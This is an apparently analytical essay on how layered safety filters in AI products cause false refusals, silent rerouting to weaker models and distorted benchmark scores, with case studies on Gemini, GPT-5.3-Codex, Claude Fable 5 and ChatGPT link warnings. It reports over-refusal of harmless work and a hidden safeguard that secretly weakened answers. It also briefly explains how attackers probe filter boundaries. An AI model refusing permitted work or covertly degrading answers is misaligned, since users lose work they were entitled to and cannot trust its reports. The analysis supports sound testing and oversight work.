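The refusal rates don't predict how often a current product would refuse harmless requests. Vicuna-7B dates from 2023 and Qwen2.5-1.5B from 2024, and both are much smaller than the models in today's leading chatbots. A newer model that rarely refuses harmless requests may be much harder to push into refusing them. The harmless prompts were also unusually difficult. On 400 more prompts from OR-Bench, a collection for studying excessive refusals, the seven layers refused 398, but the added instruction alone caused 86% to fail.

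Repeating the experiment with Llama-2-7b, a more cautious model from 2023, gave no further evidence about how layers interact. The model refused half of the first 100 prompts with no added layers, and every prompt when all seven layers were added. The interactions seen in the original experiment could still occur in larger products, which also put instructions before the user's request and sometimes rewrite it.

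### Gemini's pictures of people

Adding instructions can also change an answer without blocking it. In February 2024, Google's Gemini chatbot produced pictures of racially diverse Nazis and seemed to refuse every request for a picture of white men. Platformer's *Google hits pause on Gemini’s people pictures* attributed this to a layer that rewrote users' prompts to make the people pictured more diverse.

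Google's own account does not confirm this explanation. In *Gemini image generation got it wrong. We'll do better*, Raghavan (2024), then a senior vice president at Google, blamed "tuning" that was meant to show a range of people but failed to account for requests where a range was clearly wrong. He wrote that the model had also become more cautious than Google intended and refused some innocuous prompts. "Tuning" could mean adding instructions to prompts, retraining a model or both. Mobile World Live reported that Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, called the feature "well-intended" but said Google had applied it "too bluntly", which does not confirm the explanation either.

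Rewriting is still the more likely explanation. Platformer had seen OpenAI's image generator DALL-E 3 do the same thing inside ChatGPT, adding gender and racial diversity to prompts. Google Cloud's *Use prompt rewriter* describes a language model that adds detail to developers' image requests, and several versions of Google's Imagen 3 and 4 image models use it by default. In one example, it turns an 18-word request for a painting of a raccoon in a top hat into a description of about 130 words. This is a different product from the 2024 chatbot, and its stated purpose is better image quality, so it shows only that Google has rewriting layers.

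The mechanism determines which test would have found the fault. If a separate layer rewrote the prompts, the image model might have drawn German soldiers of the 1930s correctly from the user's own words. The rewriting might also have worked well for a request such as "football players", where Raghavan says many users would want a range of people. In that case, only a test of both parts together, on historical prompts, would have exposed the problem. If Google had trained the preference into the image model, testing that model alone would have been enough.

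A developer can distinguish these causes by running the same prompts with the rewriter on and off. Google Cloud provides a setting for this, but returns the rewritten text only when the original prompt has fewer than 30 words. For longer prompts, a developer has to infer the change from the pictures. A content filter that runs before the rewriter cannot check the words the rewriter adds. If the filter runs afterward, it may block a harmless request because of those words.

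Google paused Gemini's generation of pictures of people and began to restore it in August 2024. In *New in Gemini*, Google credited technical improvements, "improved evaluation sets" and red-teaming, in which testers try to make a system fail. The better evaluation sets were probably the most relevant change, because people could find the original fault without attacking Gemini. Dave Willner, formerly OpenAI's head of trust and safety, told Platformer that the problem was solvable but needed a lot of work, and that Google's staff probably hadn't had the resources to do it properly in the time available.

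### A test before release

A release test should run the whole product with every layer on, through the same app customers will use. The names blocked in ChatGPT worked normally through the developer interface, so a test there would have missed the fault. The layers should run in their intended order and with their intended thresholds. Some test accounts should contain stored memories and uploaded files, because filters may read those too.

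The developer needs two sets of harmless requests. A random sample of ordinary use shows how often customers will encounter false refusals, and a set of requests that merely sound dangerous helps find the filters' mistakes. These results are best reported separately, because an average would describe neither ordinary use nor the difficult cases. For example, when Alotaibi and Ahmed set one probe to block 1% of general instructions, it blocked 26% of the harmless prompts that resembled harmful ones.

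The harmful set should likewise mix obvious requests with subtler ones, since obvious requests alone may make a weak system look safe. The set doesn't have to be huge to show whether two layers miss the same requests. With two filters that each miss 10%, a set of 200 harmful requests should produce about two joint misses if the filters' misses are independent and about ten if their correlation is 0.43. If the developer uses any of these requests to choose thresholds, the final test needs new ones.

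Next, the developer repeats both sets in a private copy of the system with each layer removed in turn. Seven layers require eight runs, including the one with everything on. If removing a layer barely changes the harmful answers but prevents many false refusals, the layer is probably not worth keeping. A small change is harder to interpret, because another layer may stop the same requests. Removing every possible pair would take another 21 runs, so it makes sense to start with pairs where at least one layer changes the request or the instructions.

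Using the same requests in every run makes small differences easier to detect. Suppose removing a layer changes the outcome for ten harmless requests, with nine going from refused to answered and one from answered to refused. If the layer had no real effect, a split at least that uneven would occur only about 2% of the time.

Some outcomes will change even if the developer removes nothing. Alotaibi and Ahmed reran 700 identical prompts with settings meant to give the same answer every time, and about one answer in sixteen changed. They traced this to tiny rounding differences that depend on which requests the computer processes together. The developer can run the complete system twice to see how much variation to expect before attributing a change to a layer.

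The scoring needs checking as well. Cognetti and Krishnamachari identified refusals by searching for typical phrases, which misclassified a good answer about pineapples joining political parties as a refusal. Language models also make scoring mistakes. The model that graded answers for Alotaibi and Ahmed gave different verdicts on whether an answer was harmful in 4.7% of repeated pairs. People should therefore read a random sample of the answers, along with every case where removing a layer changed the result.

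The number of harmless test requests needed depends on how low a false-block rate the developer wants to demonstrate. The rule of thumb for retiring a blocklist entry applies here, so if the system blocks none of about 3,000 independent harmless requests, the developer can rule out a rate above 0.1% with 95% confidence. Rewording 100 questions 30 times each does not give 3,000 independent trials, because a filter that blocks a question will often block its rewordings.

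A test that allows no false blocks will often fail a good system. A system that wrongly blocks 0.02% of harmless requests, well below the 0.1% limit, has about a 45% chance of blocking at least one of 3,000. With 10,000 requests, the developer can allow up to four false blocks and still rule out a rate above 0.1%. The same system would then pass about 95% of the time. A larger test costs more, but the developer can reuse it to catch regressions after release.

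A developer needs these sample sizes for each group of users it wants to measure separately, such as biologists or Burmese speakers. If it divides 3,000 requests equally among ten languages and sees no false blocks, the 300 requests in each language rule out only rates above about 1%. Showing that the rate is below about 0.1% in every language would take about 30,000 requests, preferably written by fluent speakers, since translations of English questions may miss how people ask.

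## Deciding what happens when a filter fires

Even a well-tested filter flags some harmless requests, and how serious each mistake is depends largely on what the system does next. Developers have at least seven options.

| Response | What the user can tell | What a mistaken flag costs | What someone probing the filter learns |
|---|---|---|---|
| Refusal with a reason | A filter stopped the request, and roughly why | The answer, though the user can rephrase or complain | The filter fired, and on what subject |
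| Generic error | Something went wrong | The answer, plus time spent retrying | Little from one error, more from several |
| Cut-off answer | The answer stopped early, if the user notices | Part of the answer | Roughly where in the text the filter fired |
| Visible fallback | A weaker model answered | Some quality | The filter fired |
| Silent fallback | Nothing, unless the user checks the logs | Some quality, and misplaced trust in the answer | Little, unless the logs name the model |
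| Deliberately weakened answer | Almost nothing | Some quality, and misplaced trust in the answer | Very little |
| Account restriction | Access is limited, but often not which request caused it | Unrelated work as well | Little about any one request |

Honest users and attackers see the same message, so a developer cannot explain a block to one group without explaining it to the other. But a vague message gives a filter only limited protection. ChatGPT's error for blocked names gave no reason, and users still found five more blocked names within days. Someone who repeats a request can tell a filter from a network fault, but someone who sees the error once learns nothing useful.

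A sensible compromise is to tell the user which subject triggered the filter, such as cybersecurity, but withhold the score and the matching text. A user who was only editing a résumé can then see that the filter made a mistake and report it. An attacker already knows the subject of the request, so the message reveals little beyond the fact that the filter fired.

Cut-off answers are most dangerous when they look complete. Half a list of drug interactions may pass for a whole one, especially if another program reads it. If the filter has to stop an answer partway, the system should at least mark it as unfinished.

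### GPT-5.3-Codex and the older model

OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex, a model for writing software, on 5 February 2026. It was the first model the company treated as "High" capability in cybersecurity, a level that requires extra safeguards under its risk policy. OpenAI's launch post, *Introducing GPT‑5.3‑Codex* (2026), disclosed that the system might send requests with signs of cyber risk to GPT-5.2 instead. At first, OpenAI did not notify programmers when this happened to their requests.

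A week later, a subscriber asked about it on the technology forum Hacker News, in a post titled *GPT-5.3-Codex being silently routed to GPT-5.2?* (2026). The subscriber wrote that Codex had worked normally that morning but became much slower in the afternoon and had a "very different feeling". The subscriber then turned on detailed logs, which listed GPT-5.2 as the model that had answered.

Slowness alone would have been a poor sign of rerouting. OpenAI advertised GPT-5.3-Codex as 25% faster than its predecessor, but one programmer in *Introducing GPT-5.3-Codex*, a thread on the company's user forum, found it about three times slower on launch day. OpenAI's test results better indicate what rerouted users lost.

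| Test | GPT-5.3-Codex | GPT-5.2 |
|---|---|---|
| SWE-Bench Pro (software engineering) | 56.8% | 55.6% |
| Terminal-Bench 2.0 (command-line tasks) | 77.3% | 62.2% |
| OSWorld-Verified (using a desktop computer) | 64.7% | 37.9% |
| Cybersecurity challenges | 77.6% | 67.7% |

GPT-5.2, the older model, did nearly as well on SWE-Bench Pro but was much worse at operating a computer. On the cybersecurity challenges, where OpenAI wanted a weaker model, it scored only ten points lower. Points on different tests are not strictly comparable, and these challenges may miss the skills that worried OpenAI most. Still, falling back to GPT-5.2 seems to have sacrificed a good deal of ordinary ability while leaving most of the measured cyber ability in place.

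OpenAI did not say in its launch post or documentation how many users this affected. It expected "a very small portion of traffic" to be rerouted, but that could include all of some users' work. OpenAI was also vague about the fault, writing that automated detection could mistake legitimate work for suspicious activity and that the company was still calibrating its policies and classifiers. Some users online blamed a bug that OpenAI had since fixed, but the documentation describes only imprecise detection.

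The mistakes were worse because OpenAI applied some checks to whole accounts. According to Zvi Mowshowitz's summary of the system card in *ChatGPT-5.3-Codex Is Also Good At Coding*, the company tracked accounts by risk level. OpenAI said in February that it planned to replace account-level checks with checks on individual requests in most cases. But in late April, Vaughan (2026) reported in *Codex CLI Cyber Safety* that repeated flags could still send all of an account's requests to GPT-5.2. He collected complaints from several users, including a programmer doing routine user-interface work and an entrant in a machine-learning competition.

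Counting flags per account can penalise people for using the product a lot. If a classifier wrongly flags 0.5% of harmless requests, a programmer whose agent makes 1,000 requests a week will get about five false flags. A rule that restricted any account with five flags a week would restrict many such programmers, while someone who made a single dangerous request would stay under the limit. A rule based on the share of requests flagged, or on how serious they were, would be fairer.

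Notices improved within weeks. OpenAI's *Codex changelog* (2026) records that a February version of the desktop app added a warning when the system downgraded the selected model. Vaughan quotes a less helpful banner, which mentioned multiple flags for possible cybersecurity risk and warned that "Responses may take longer" but left out the change of model. That change probably mattered more to most users than the delay.

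OpenAI responds differently to companies that build products on its models. OpenAI's *Cybersecurity checks* says that when suspicious activity passes a threshold, OpenAI may temporarily revoke access and return an error with the code "cyber_policy". If the company has not given each of its users a separate identifier, one person's activity can cause the whole organisation to lose access. With identifiers, OpenAI can restrict only that person, after warnings and a human review. Restrictions last seven days unless the customer appeals successfully.

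An account can also lose access for reasons unrelated to dangerous requests. In the forum thread *Possible GPT-5.6 Sol routing mismatch*, one user described a banner warning that someone else might be using the account. The user followed all the instructions, including turning off a VPN, but could still use only the smaller GPT-5.5 mini and had not heard back from support.

### Fable 5's hidden safeguard

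OpenAI's rerouting became a silent fallback because the notices were missing, but Anthropic deliberately made one of Claude Fable 5's safeguards invisible. According to the system card, published with the model on 9 June 2026, Fable 5 would give less effective help with requests "targeting frontier LLM development", such as building the infrastructure to train large models. Anthropic worried that its model would speed up rival developers who lacked comparable safeguards.

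Interconnects reproduced the passage, which listed three ways the system could make an answer worse. It could change the prompt, push the model's internal activity in a chosen direction, or apply a small set of extra trained weights. The user would still get an answer from Fable 5, without being told that the system had made it worse.

The reaction was immediate and mostly hostile. Nathan Lambert wrote that a model that becomes less intelligent without notifying him is "categorically misaligned". Goldman reported that Dean Ball, a former White House adviser on AI, called the policy "secret sabotage". Understanding AI described a worry that the secrecy would keep academics from testing the model properly. By the evening of 10 June, Anthropic had apologised and promised to make the safeguard visible. Flagged requests would go to Opus 4.8 with a notice, as flagged cybersecurity and biology requests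 already did. Fortune (2026) added that software developers would receive a reason for each flagged request.

Anthropic said it originally chose an invisible safeguard because making a visible one robust against probing takes time, whereas it could target an invisible one more narrowly and release it quickly "with very few false positives" (quoted in Willison, 2026).

This argument has some merit. Suppose a safeguard lowers a model's success rate on some type of task from 80% to 60%. If a notice appears whenever the filter fires, an attacker can tell from a single request whether it triggered the filter. Without a notice, the attacker has to compare success rates, which would take about 80 tasks with the safeguard and 80 without it to have a good chance of detecting the drop. Mapping the filter's exact boundary this way would be extremely slow, so the developer needs less of a safety margin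 around it.

But honest users would have needed just as many tasks to find a mistake. A student whose training code kept failing could not easily have told a hard problem from a false positive. An evaluator might have measured the weakened answers and published them as Fable 5's normal performance. Even if the safeguard affected little traffic, everyone working on AI would have had reason to doubt a disappointing answer.

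Hiding a safeguard also makes its errors harder to correct. Users cannot report false positives they never notice, so Anthropic would have had to find nearly all of them by checking samples itself. The company had the data to do this, but it would have lost reports from specialists who can recognise that a flagged request is harmless.

The critics were right about the secrecy, and later events weaken Anthropic's case further. When Anthropic made the safeguard visible, it warned that users might see more false positives while it refined its classifiers. By September, it counted frontier AI development among the subjects with its lowest false positive rates. Anthropic published no rates, so the visible filter may still be broader than the hidden one would have been, but evidently a visible filter could become fairly precise within three months.

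Making the restriction visible did not resolve every complaint. Jeremy Howard, who co-founded the research group Fast.ai, objected that Anthropic could use its top model for frontier research while restricting everyone else. Willison welcomed the change but wanted Anthropic to drop the restriction altogether. Lambert praised the quick correction but said it did not fully restore trust.

### Where flagged requests go now

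At launch, Fable 5 sent flagged requests to Opus 4.8. By autumn 2026, which model received a flagged request depended on its subject, and some of Anthropic's Opus models also had fallbacks. The table combines Anthropic's help page for Fable 5 and 5.1 with its *Why Claude switched models in your conversation with Opus 5*.

| Subject of the flagged request | From Fable 5 or 5.1 | From Opus 5.5 | From Opus 5 |
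|---|---|---|---|
| Offensive cybersecurity | Opus 4.8 | Opus 4.8 | Opus 4.8 |
| Dual-use biology | Opus 5 | Opus 5 | No fallback |
| Frontier AI development | An Opus model | Opus 5 | No fallback |
| Extracting the model's reasoning | An Opus model | Outright block | Outright block |

A good fallback is weak at the dangerous task and strong at everything else, so the best choice can differ by subject. Anthropic sends biology requests to Opus 5 because it considers that model less able than Fable 5 to help with harmful biological work. Opus 5 has its own cybersecurity fallback, so sending Fable 5's cybersecurity requests there could trigger a second fallback.

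After a fallback in the app, the conversation stays on the weaker model until the user switches back. Even then, the filter may fire again because the original request is still in the conversation. One false positive can therefore affect many later questions. If users turn off automatic switching, a flagged request pauses the conversation, and they can edit the request or send it to another model.

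Developers whose software connects to Fable 5 directly have to set up the fallback. Until they do, a blocked request returns the code 200, which normally means success, and a separate field with the reason the model stopped. A program that checks only the code could mistake a blocked request for a completed one.

Anthropic also uses billing to discourage probing. If a biology filter blocks a request before the answer begins, a customer who pays by the token still pays for the input. The same rule covers blocks for frontier AI development and for attempts to extract the model's reasoning, but not for cybersecurity, where false positives are more common. The charge may deter attackers who send very large volumes, but an honest customer with one long document can lose more than an attacker who sends many short questions. At Fable 5's launch price of $10 per million input tokens, a mistaken block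 on a 150,000-token report costs $1.50, while 1,000 test questions of 100 tokens each cost about $1.

### One model, several scores

Fallbacks make it difficult to say how good a model is, because a test may measure two models at once. Suppose filters stop a share *r* of the questions, the main model scores *a* on the rest, and the fallback model scores *b* on the ones it receives. The combined score is

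(1 − *r*)*a* + *rb*.

If the tester counts each refusal as a failure, *b* becomes zero and the score falls by *rb*. Vals AI, a company that tests models, published Fable 5's results both ways.

| Test | Opus 4.8 answers the refused questions | Refusals count as failures |
|---|---|---|
| Vals Index (a range of economically useful tasks) | 75.14% | 74.92% |
| GPQA Diamond (graduate-level science) | 93.18%, second place | 55.56%, 94th place |

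The same filters lowered the score by 0.22 points on one test and 37.62 points on the other. Since the fallback model cannot score above 100%, the filters must have blocked at least 37.62% of the GPQA questions. The higher score is closer to what app users got, because the app switched to Opus 4.8 automatically. A developer who had not set up a fallback would have seen results closer to the lower score. Neither score measures how well Fable 5 alone answers science questions.

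Artificial Analysis, another testing company, included the fallback answers and ranked Fable 5 first on its Intelligence Index, with a score of 64.9. Opus 4.8 had answered about 8% of the tasks. If those tasks were of average difficulty, counting them as failures would have lowered Fable 5's score by about five points, enough to put it behind Opus 4.8.

Agents' Last Exam, a test of long tasks for AI agents, also compared models on only the tasks that Fable 5 completed without help from Opus 4.8. Fable 5 passed 22.8% of these, GPT-5.5 passed 23.8%, and Opus 4.8 passed 15.8%. On the tasks where Fable 5's safeguards brought in Opus 4.8, the pass rate was 17.6%. Across all tasks, Fable 5 scored 22.0% and GPT-5.5 scored 24.0%. *Claude Fable 5’s Benchmark Problems* also reports that Fable 5 refused about 35% of the tasks. That share would give a combined score of about 21.0% rather than 22.0%,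 so the evaluators may have weighted tasks unequally or counted refusals differently.

The best way to isolate the main model's ability is to compare every model on only the tasks that triggered no filter. The result can still mislead, because filters mainly remove science and security tasks and the score therefore mostly reflects ability on other tasks. A buyer who wants help with biology needs a score that includes the fallback's answers.

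Evaluators could calculate these scores only because Anthropic's software recorded the switches. Its coding tool put them in a separate log entry instead of in the answer, so testers had to search for them. The hidden safeguard would have produced no refusal or change of model for them to count. Any published score also needs a date, because a developer can retune its filters at any time. Anthropic's August change to the biology classifier probably made the 55.56% figure out of date.

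### Verified access

A classifier often cannot distinguish an attacker from a defender, so a developer can check who is asking. OpenAI's *Introducing Trusted Access for Cyber* (2026) announced such a scheme alongside GPT-5.3-Codex. Individuals could verify their identity on a website, and businesses could request access for whole teams.

The argument for such schemes is that the rarer misuse is in a group, the larger the share of flags that are wrong. If misuse is very rare among verified security professionals, relaxing the filter for them gives up very little protection and prevents many interruptions to their work. But an identity check does not establish what someone intends to do, and a stolen account with relaxed filters would be very useful to an attacker.

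OpenAI's requirements have grown accordingly. Its scheme is now part of a programme called Daybreak, and in its troubleshooting guide OpenAI tells individual members to check their identity verification, extra account security and hardware security keys. Approval covers particular models, products and projects. Approval alone does not relax the filters, and the user or organisation must also switch Daybreak on for the request. On GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6.2 Sol, OpenAI relaxes the filters only for members of the higher tier, Daybreak Red, and keeps the standard safeguards for members of the lower tier, Daybreak Blue.

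Anthropic runs separate programmes for cybersecurity and the life sciences. The cybersecurity programme covers Opus 4.8 and Opus 5, but did not yet cover Opus 5.5 in autumn 2026. The life sciences programme accepts organisations doing legitimate research, so it would be little help to a student whose homework question triggered a biology filter.

Verification is a much worse remedy for people the filter has misread. In *Cannot use GPT-5.3-Codex on Codex Cloud*, a user complained about having to provide government identification and a selfie video despite paying $2,400 a year. If nine of every 100 flagged accounts belong to people misusing the model, requiring verification from all 100 would mean asking 91 innocent customers for documents. Some will refuse for good reasons, such as distrust of the company that stores the data. OpenAI acknowledged in February that Trusted Access "may not be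 a good fit for everyone" and said it wanted very few users to need it.

Verification did not always work either. The Hacker News user who had found GPT-5.2 in their logs later reported that the rerouting had returned even after verification. In July, Vaughan (2026) listed further complaints about Codex, including one that GPT-5.6's classifiers had made the app "operationally unusable" for defensive security work. In another, a user reported repeated interruptions during ordinary maintenance of local code. An exemption for professionals would not help that person unless maintaining code counted as security work.

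Verified access therefore makes most sense for people who regularly need help with dual-use work. For everyone else, the developer should correct the mistaken flag without asking for identification, and restrict only the request that triggered it. OpenAI offers part of this. Someone who is repeatedly blocked can contact support with the exact safety message, the time, the model and, if available, the request ID, but a person whose request was silently rerouted would have no safety message to send. OpenAI says that a thumbs-down on a response helps improve its systems but does not immediately lift account-level checks.

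## Finding and repairing the fault after release

A complaint about a blocked request or a poor answer rarely shows which layer is at fault. In March 2026, ChatGPT warned users that links to WinRed, a fundraising site for Republican candidates in the United States, might be unsafe, but showed no such warning for ActBlue, the Democratic equivalent. OpenAI blamed a technical glitch, according to *ChatGPT Flags Republican Fundraising Links as Unsafe, Raising Bias Concerns*, an AI-written entry in the OECD's incident monitor.

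"Technical glitch" could describe several faults, each needing a different repair. Someone might have put WinRed on a list of suspicious sites by mistake, a classifier might have scored its pages as fraudulent, or a lookup that normally clears well-known sites might have failed. The base model could also have written the warning itself.

ChatGPT has good reason to be careful with links, because a web address can carry personal information. In an example from OpenAI's *ChatGPT generated links*, a user asks where to buy cars and gets a link containing the word "London", which tells the car site where the user lives. Donation links often contain codes that identify the email or advert that brought the donor, so a filter that looks for personal data might flag them. But ActBlue links can contain such codes too, so the codes alone would not explain the difference.

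### Reproducing the failure

The operator should start by saving the request, before a filter update or an expiring log destroys the evidence. For a WinRed warning, that means saving the whole conversation, the exact link with all its codes, the wording of the warning, the time, the app version and the account settings. *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* (Sidhu, Scholefield and colleagues, 2026) recommends preserving organisational context as well, such as recent design changes and who approved them. Those records might show that a new list of suspicious sites went live on the day the warnings began.

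Privacy rules can make faults harder to investigate. Anthropic limits its engineers' access to conversations, especially ones users have not submitted as feedback, and found that this slowed its investigation of several faults in 2025. A report button that lets users consent to sharing the conversation solves much of the problem. A log of only versions, scores and decisions is also useful, and exposes far less than one that includes the conversation text.

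The log should record which model answered, which servers ran it, which layer acted, which list entry or score triggered that layer, and the version of each filter. With this record, the operator might find the source of the WinRed warning in minutes, rather than having to work backwards from what the user saw.

Next, the operator replays the request in a private copy of the system with the same version of every component. Replaying it in the live system can mislead, because a colleague may already have changed the filter. A single replay may miss an intermittent fault. The operator needs about 370 independent replays for a 95% chance of seeing a fault that affects 0.8% of requests, but only 18 for one that affects 16%.

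If the failure recurs, the operator runs each layer separately. For WinRed, the operator gives the link to the link checker alone, searches the blocklists for the site's address, and asks the base model the original question with no filters. If the link checker flags the address when run alone, it is the obvious cause. If every layer passes the request when run alone, the operator has to try combinations of layers, as in a release test.

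Comparing the app with the developer interface narrows the search further. The names that stopped ChatGPT in 2024 worked normally in the developer interface, which pointed to a filter in the app. The same comparison would help with WinRed, but the app may also add instructions and stored memories to a request. A difference between the two therefore points to the app, but the operator still has to switch off the app's parts one at a time to find the cause.

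### What a matched test can show

In a matched test, the tester sends two requests that differ in only one respect. For WinRed, the tester could send the same sentence from the same account, in a new chat each time, and change only the link. If ChatGPT flagged the WinRed link ten times out of ten and never flagged the ActBlue link, the difference would be very unlikely to be due to chance.

However, those 20 trials cover only two sites. They would establish that ChatGPT treats WinRed differently from ActBlue, but would provide little evidence about how it treats Republican sites in general. If a link checker wrongly flags 5% of legitimate donation sites, regardless of party, the chance that it flags exactly one site in a given pair is 2 × 0.05 × 0.95, or 9.5%. It would therefore not be very surprising for a filter with no political pattern to wrongly flag only one party's main fundraising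 site.

Testing for a political pattern requires many more sites, such as 20 Republican and 20 Democratic campaign sites of similar age and popularity. If the system flagged six Republican sites and no Democratic ones, a split that uneven would occur only about 2% of the time if party made no difference. Testing more pages on WinRed and ActBlue is not a substitute, because the two platforms are run by different companies and also serve different parties. Testing candidates' own websites, or a payment service that both parties use, would separate the effect of the party from the effect of the company.

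Matched tests can also help find the cause. The tester could remove the tracking codes from a WinRed link, or compare the site's home page with a candidate's donation page. If the warning disappears without the codes, the checker is probably reacting to them. If the warning appears on every page, the cause is more likely a rule about the whole site.

Even a very good matched test cannot show what anyone intended. A filter might use an apparently neutral rule, such as flagging sites that attract many fraud complaints, and still penalise one party because its opponents complain more. To find evidence of intent, an investigator would need records of who added the rule or labelled the training examples, and why, which only OpenAI has.

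OpenAI's explanation may well be correct, but even an accidental fault can have unfair effects, since a safety warning could deter donors whatever caused it. To estimate the damage, OpenAI would need to count how many people saw the warning and how many of them then abandoned the link.

The last step is to compare when the complaints began with a list of recent changes. If the WinRed warnings began an hour after a filter update, the operator can undo that update in a private copy of the system and see whether the warnings stop. Timing alone is weak evidence in a company that makes dozens of changes a day, because almost any complaint will come shortly after some change.

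### When requests go to the wrong place

A routing fault can look just like a model fault, because in both cases the user sees a worse answer under the same product name. GPT-5's router, which assigned each prompt to one of four versions of the model (regular, mini, nano and pro), broke on launch day, 7 August 2025, according to VentureBeat's *OpenAI returns old models to ChatGPT*. Altman said the automatic switcher was out for "a chunk of the day", but didn't give the number of hours or the share of traffic affected.

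Users had other reasons to think GPT-5 was poor. OpenAI had withdrawn older models that some of them preferred, and Axios argued that the industry's extravagant promises made disappointment more likely. A complaint that GPT-5 seemed stupid could therefore have come from the broken switcher, the model itself, or high expectations.

In the post that Willison reproduced, Altman said that GPT-5 would seem smarter from that day and that OpenAI was changing how the switcher chose between models. Someone who got better answers afterwards could not know whether they came from the repair or the new rules. OpenAI could find out by replaying requests from the day of the failure under both sets of rules.

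Anthropic published a much more detailed account of its misrouted Sonnet 4 requests. The company had set up the wrong servers for a forthcoming version with a context window (the amount of text a model can read at once) of one million tokens. Two unrelated faults overlapped with this one. The dates below are from 2025.

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| 5 August | Misrouting begins and affects about 0.8% of Sonnet 4 requests |
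| 25–26 August | Two updates introduce separate faults in how the system chooses words |
| 29 August | A routine change in how servers share work increases the misrouting, and complaints rise sharply |
| 31 August | Misrouting reaches 16% of Sonnet 4 requests in the worst hour |
| 2 September | Anthropic rolls back one of the August updates |
| 4 September | Anthropic deploys a routing fix and begins rolling back the other update |
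| 16 September | The routing fix reaches all of Anthropic's own platforms and Google's cloud |

Anthropic deployed a fix 30 days after the misrouting began, and the fix reached all of Anthropic's own platforms after 42 days. It had not yet reached Amazon's cloud service when Anthropic published its account.

About 30% of the people who used Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, had at least one message go to the wrong type of server. The routing was "sticky", so once a request reached the wrong server, follow-ups usually went there too, and some users fared much worse than others. An engineer who replayed a failed request in a new session might have got a good answer every time, while the user who complained kept getting bad ones. A replay therefore has to copy the original route as well as the text.

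The other two faults looked even more like model errors. One occasionally put Thai or Chinese characters into answers to English questions, or caused obvious mistakes in code. The other could make the system overlook the most probable next word. The same prompt might work once and fail the next time, and the behaviour changed when engineers turned on their debugging tools.

Comparing platforms would have helped distinguish these faults from a decline in the model itself, which users of Anthropic's, Amazon's and Google's services should all have noticed. According to Anthropic, the misrouting peaked at 16% of Sonnet 4 requests overall, but at only 0.18% on Amazon's service and below 0.0004% on Google's. The character fault did not affect Amazon's or Google's service.

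Anthropic's benchmarks, spot checks and trials of updates on small groups of users missed the problem, perhaps because a fault that affects few requests lowers the average score only slightly. Suppose a model answers 80% of test questions correctly on the right servers and 40% on the wrong ones. If 16% of requests go to the wrong servers, the average falls to 73.6%, and a tester needs about 680 questions before the change and 680 after it to have an 80% chance of detecting the fall. If only 0.8% go to the wrong servers, the average falls to 79.68%, and the tester needs about 250,000 questions each time. A log of which servers handled each request could reveal the same fault without any test questions.

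Complaints rose sharply on the day of a routine change, but Anthropic did not immediately connect the two. Engineers tend to look first at updates to the model, which were not the cause in this case. A list of recent changes is therefore most useful if it includes routine ones, such as adjustments to how servers share work.

### Updates that make matters worse

One of Anthropic's August faults was a regression, which is a fault that appears when an update breaks something that used to work. In December 2024 the company found that its software sometimes dropped the most probable next token, and added a workaround. In August 2025 it rewrote the code to fix what it believed was the underlying cause, and removed the workaround. Removing it exposed a deeper fault that it had been hiding, in a fast but approximate method of finding the most probable tokens. Anthropic eventually switched to an exact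 method and accepted a small loss of efficiency.

If an old entry in a filter's blocklist has been stopping harmful answers, it may look useless because none have appeared for months.

A repair can also break harmless requests that nobody thought to test. *An Empirical Study of Production Incidents in Generative AI Cloud Services* (Chen, Yan and colleagues, 2025) describes a filter that Microsoft added to delete certain invisible characters from users' requests, because they can hide instructions that the model processes but a reader can't see. But the emoji for the flags of England, Scotland and Wales use some of the same characters, and deleting them turns all three into a plain black flag. This probably matters little in a chatbot, but it could cause errors when a user asks for a list of teams to be sorted by flag.

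Testing a new filter only on the old filter's mistakes can make a regression look like progress. Suppose a filter wrongly blocks 1,000 of 100,000 harmless requests. The developer collects those 1,000 requests, trains a new filter, and finds that it passes 800 of them. If the new filter also blocks 1,200 of the 99,000 requests that the old one passed, total false positives have risen from 1,000 to 1,400, even though they fell by 80% on the test requests.

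The test was unfair to the old filter because it contained only requests that the old filter had got wrong. Almost any replacement would have looked better, even one that decided at random. Saved complaints are still essential for checking that a particular fault is fixed. To find out whether the filter has improved overall, the developer has to repeat the full release test, which includes requests that the old filter handled correctly.

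### Choosing a repair

Quick repairs tend to have wider side effects than slow ones, although removing a single list entry can be quick and have narrow side effects. The times below are rough estimates for a developer that already has the necessary tools.

| Repair | Time needed | Main side effect |
|---|---|---|
| Remove a blocklist entry | Minutes | The harm that the entry prevented may return |
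| Move a threshold | Minutes, plus testing | Fewer errors of one kind and more of the other, across every subject the classifier covers |
| Roll back an update | Minutes to hours | Everything good in the update disappears too |
| Correct the code | Hours to days | Other parts that relied on the old behaviour may break |
| Retrain a classifier | Days to weeks | The new version may fail on requests that the old one handled well |

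The right repair for the WinRed warning depends on which layer failed. If the site was on a list of unsafe sites by mistake, removing it would be enough. If a classifier tended to flag donation sites in general, exempting WinRed would stop its warnings within minutes but leave smaller campaigns with the same problem. Raising the classifier's threshold would help those campaigns too, but would also let more fraudulent sites through. The developer would probably do best to exempt WinRed's exact address at once, so that imitations with similar names are not exempted too, and then retrain the classifier.

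Microsoft's engineers often choose a quick repair over a complete one. Chen and colleagues studied severe incidents in the company's generative-AI cloud services. Faulty code caused 21.5% of these incidents, but engineers ended only 7.6% by correcting code. They ended 15.2% with a rollback, 13.0% by changing settings and 22.4% with improvised measures, such as temporarily limiting one customer's requests. Another 19.7% ended without intervention, for example when an automatic retry succeeded. These figures cover all kinds of fault, from worn-out chips to expired passwords, so the proportions for filters may be quite different.

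Rolling back an update is attractive because engineers can do it before they understand the fault. Anthropic never reproduced one of its August faults on Sonnet 4, but rolled back the update on that model as a precaution. A filter is riskier to roll back than most software. If the update closed a serious gap, restoring the previous version would reopen it, and attackers may know about it by then. The developer can sometimes keep the new filter for the dangerous subject and restore the old one for everything else.

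A rollback can also leave the system with incompatible parts. For instance, rolling back a base model requires restoring its old activation classifiers.

After any repair, the operator should replay the saved request on every platform where the product runs. Anthropic's *Model output quality* (2025), the company's public log of its faults, reported on 12 September that the company had deployed a fix for each cause and saw no continuing problems. The routing fix did not reach all of Anthropic's own platforms until four days later, and it took longer on Amazon's. Operators can avoid this confusion by listing which platforms have the repair and which do not.

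### Why users often notice first

People, not automated monitors, reported 38.3% of the incidents in Microsoft's generative-AI services, compared with 13.7% in its other cloud services. These people included customers and Microsoft engineers. Chen and colleagues based these figures on hundreds of thousands of generative-AI incidents between June 2020 and February 2024.

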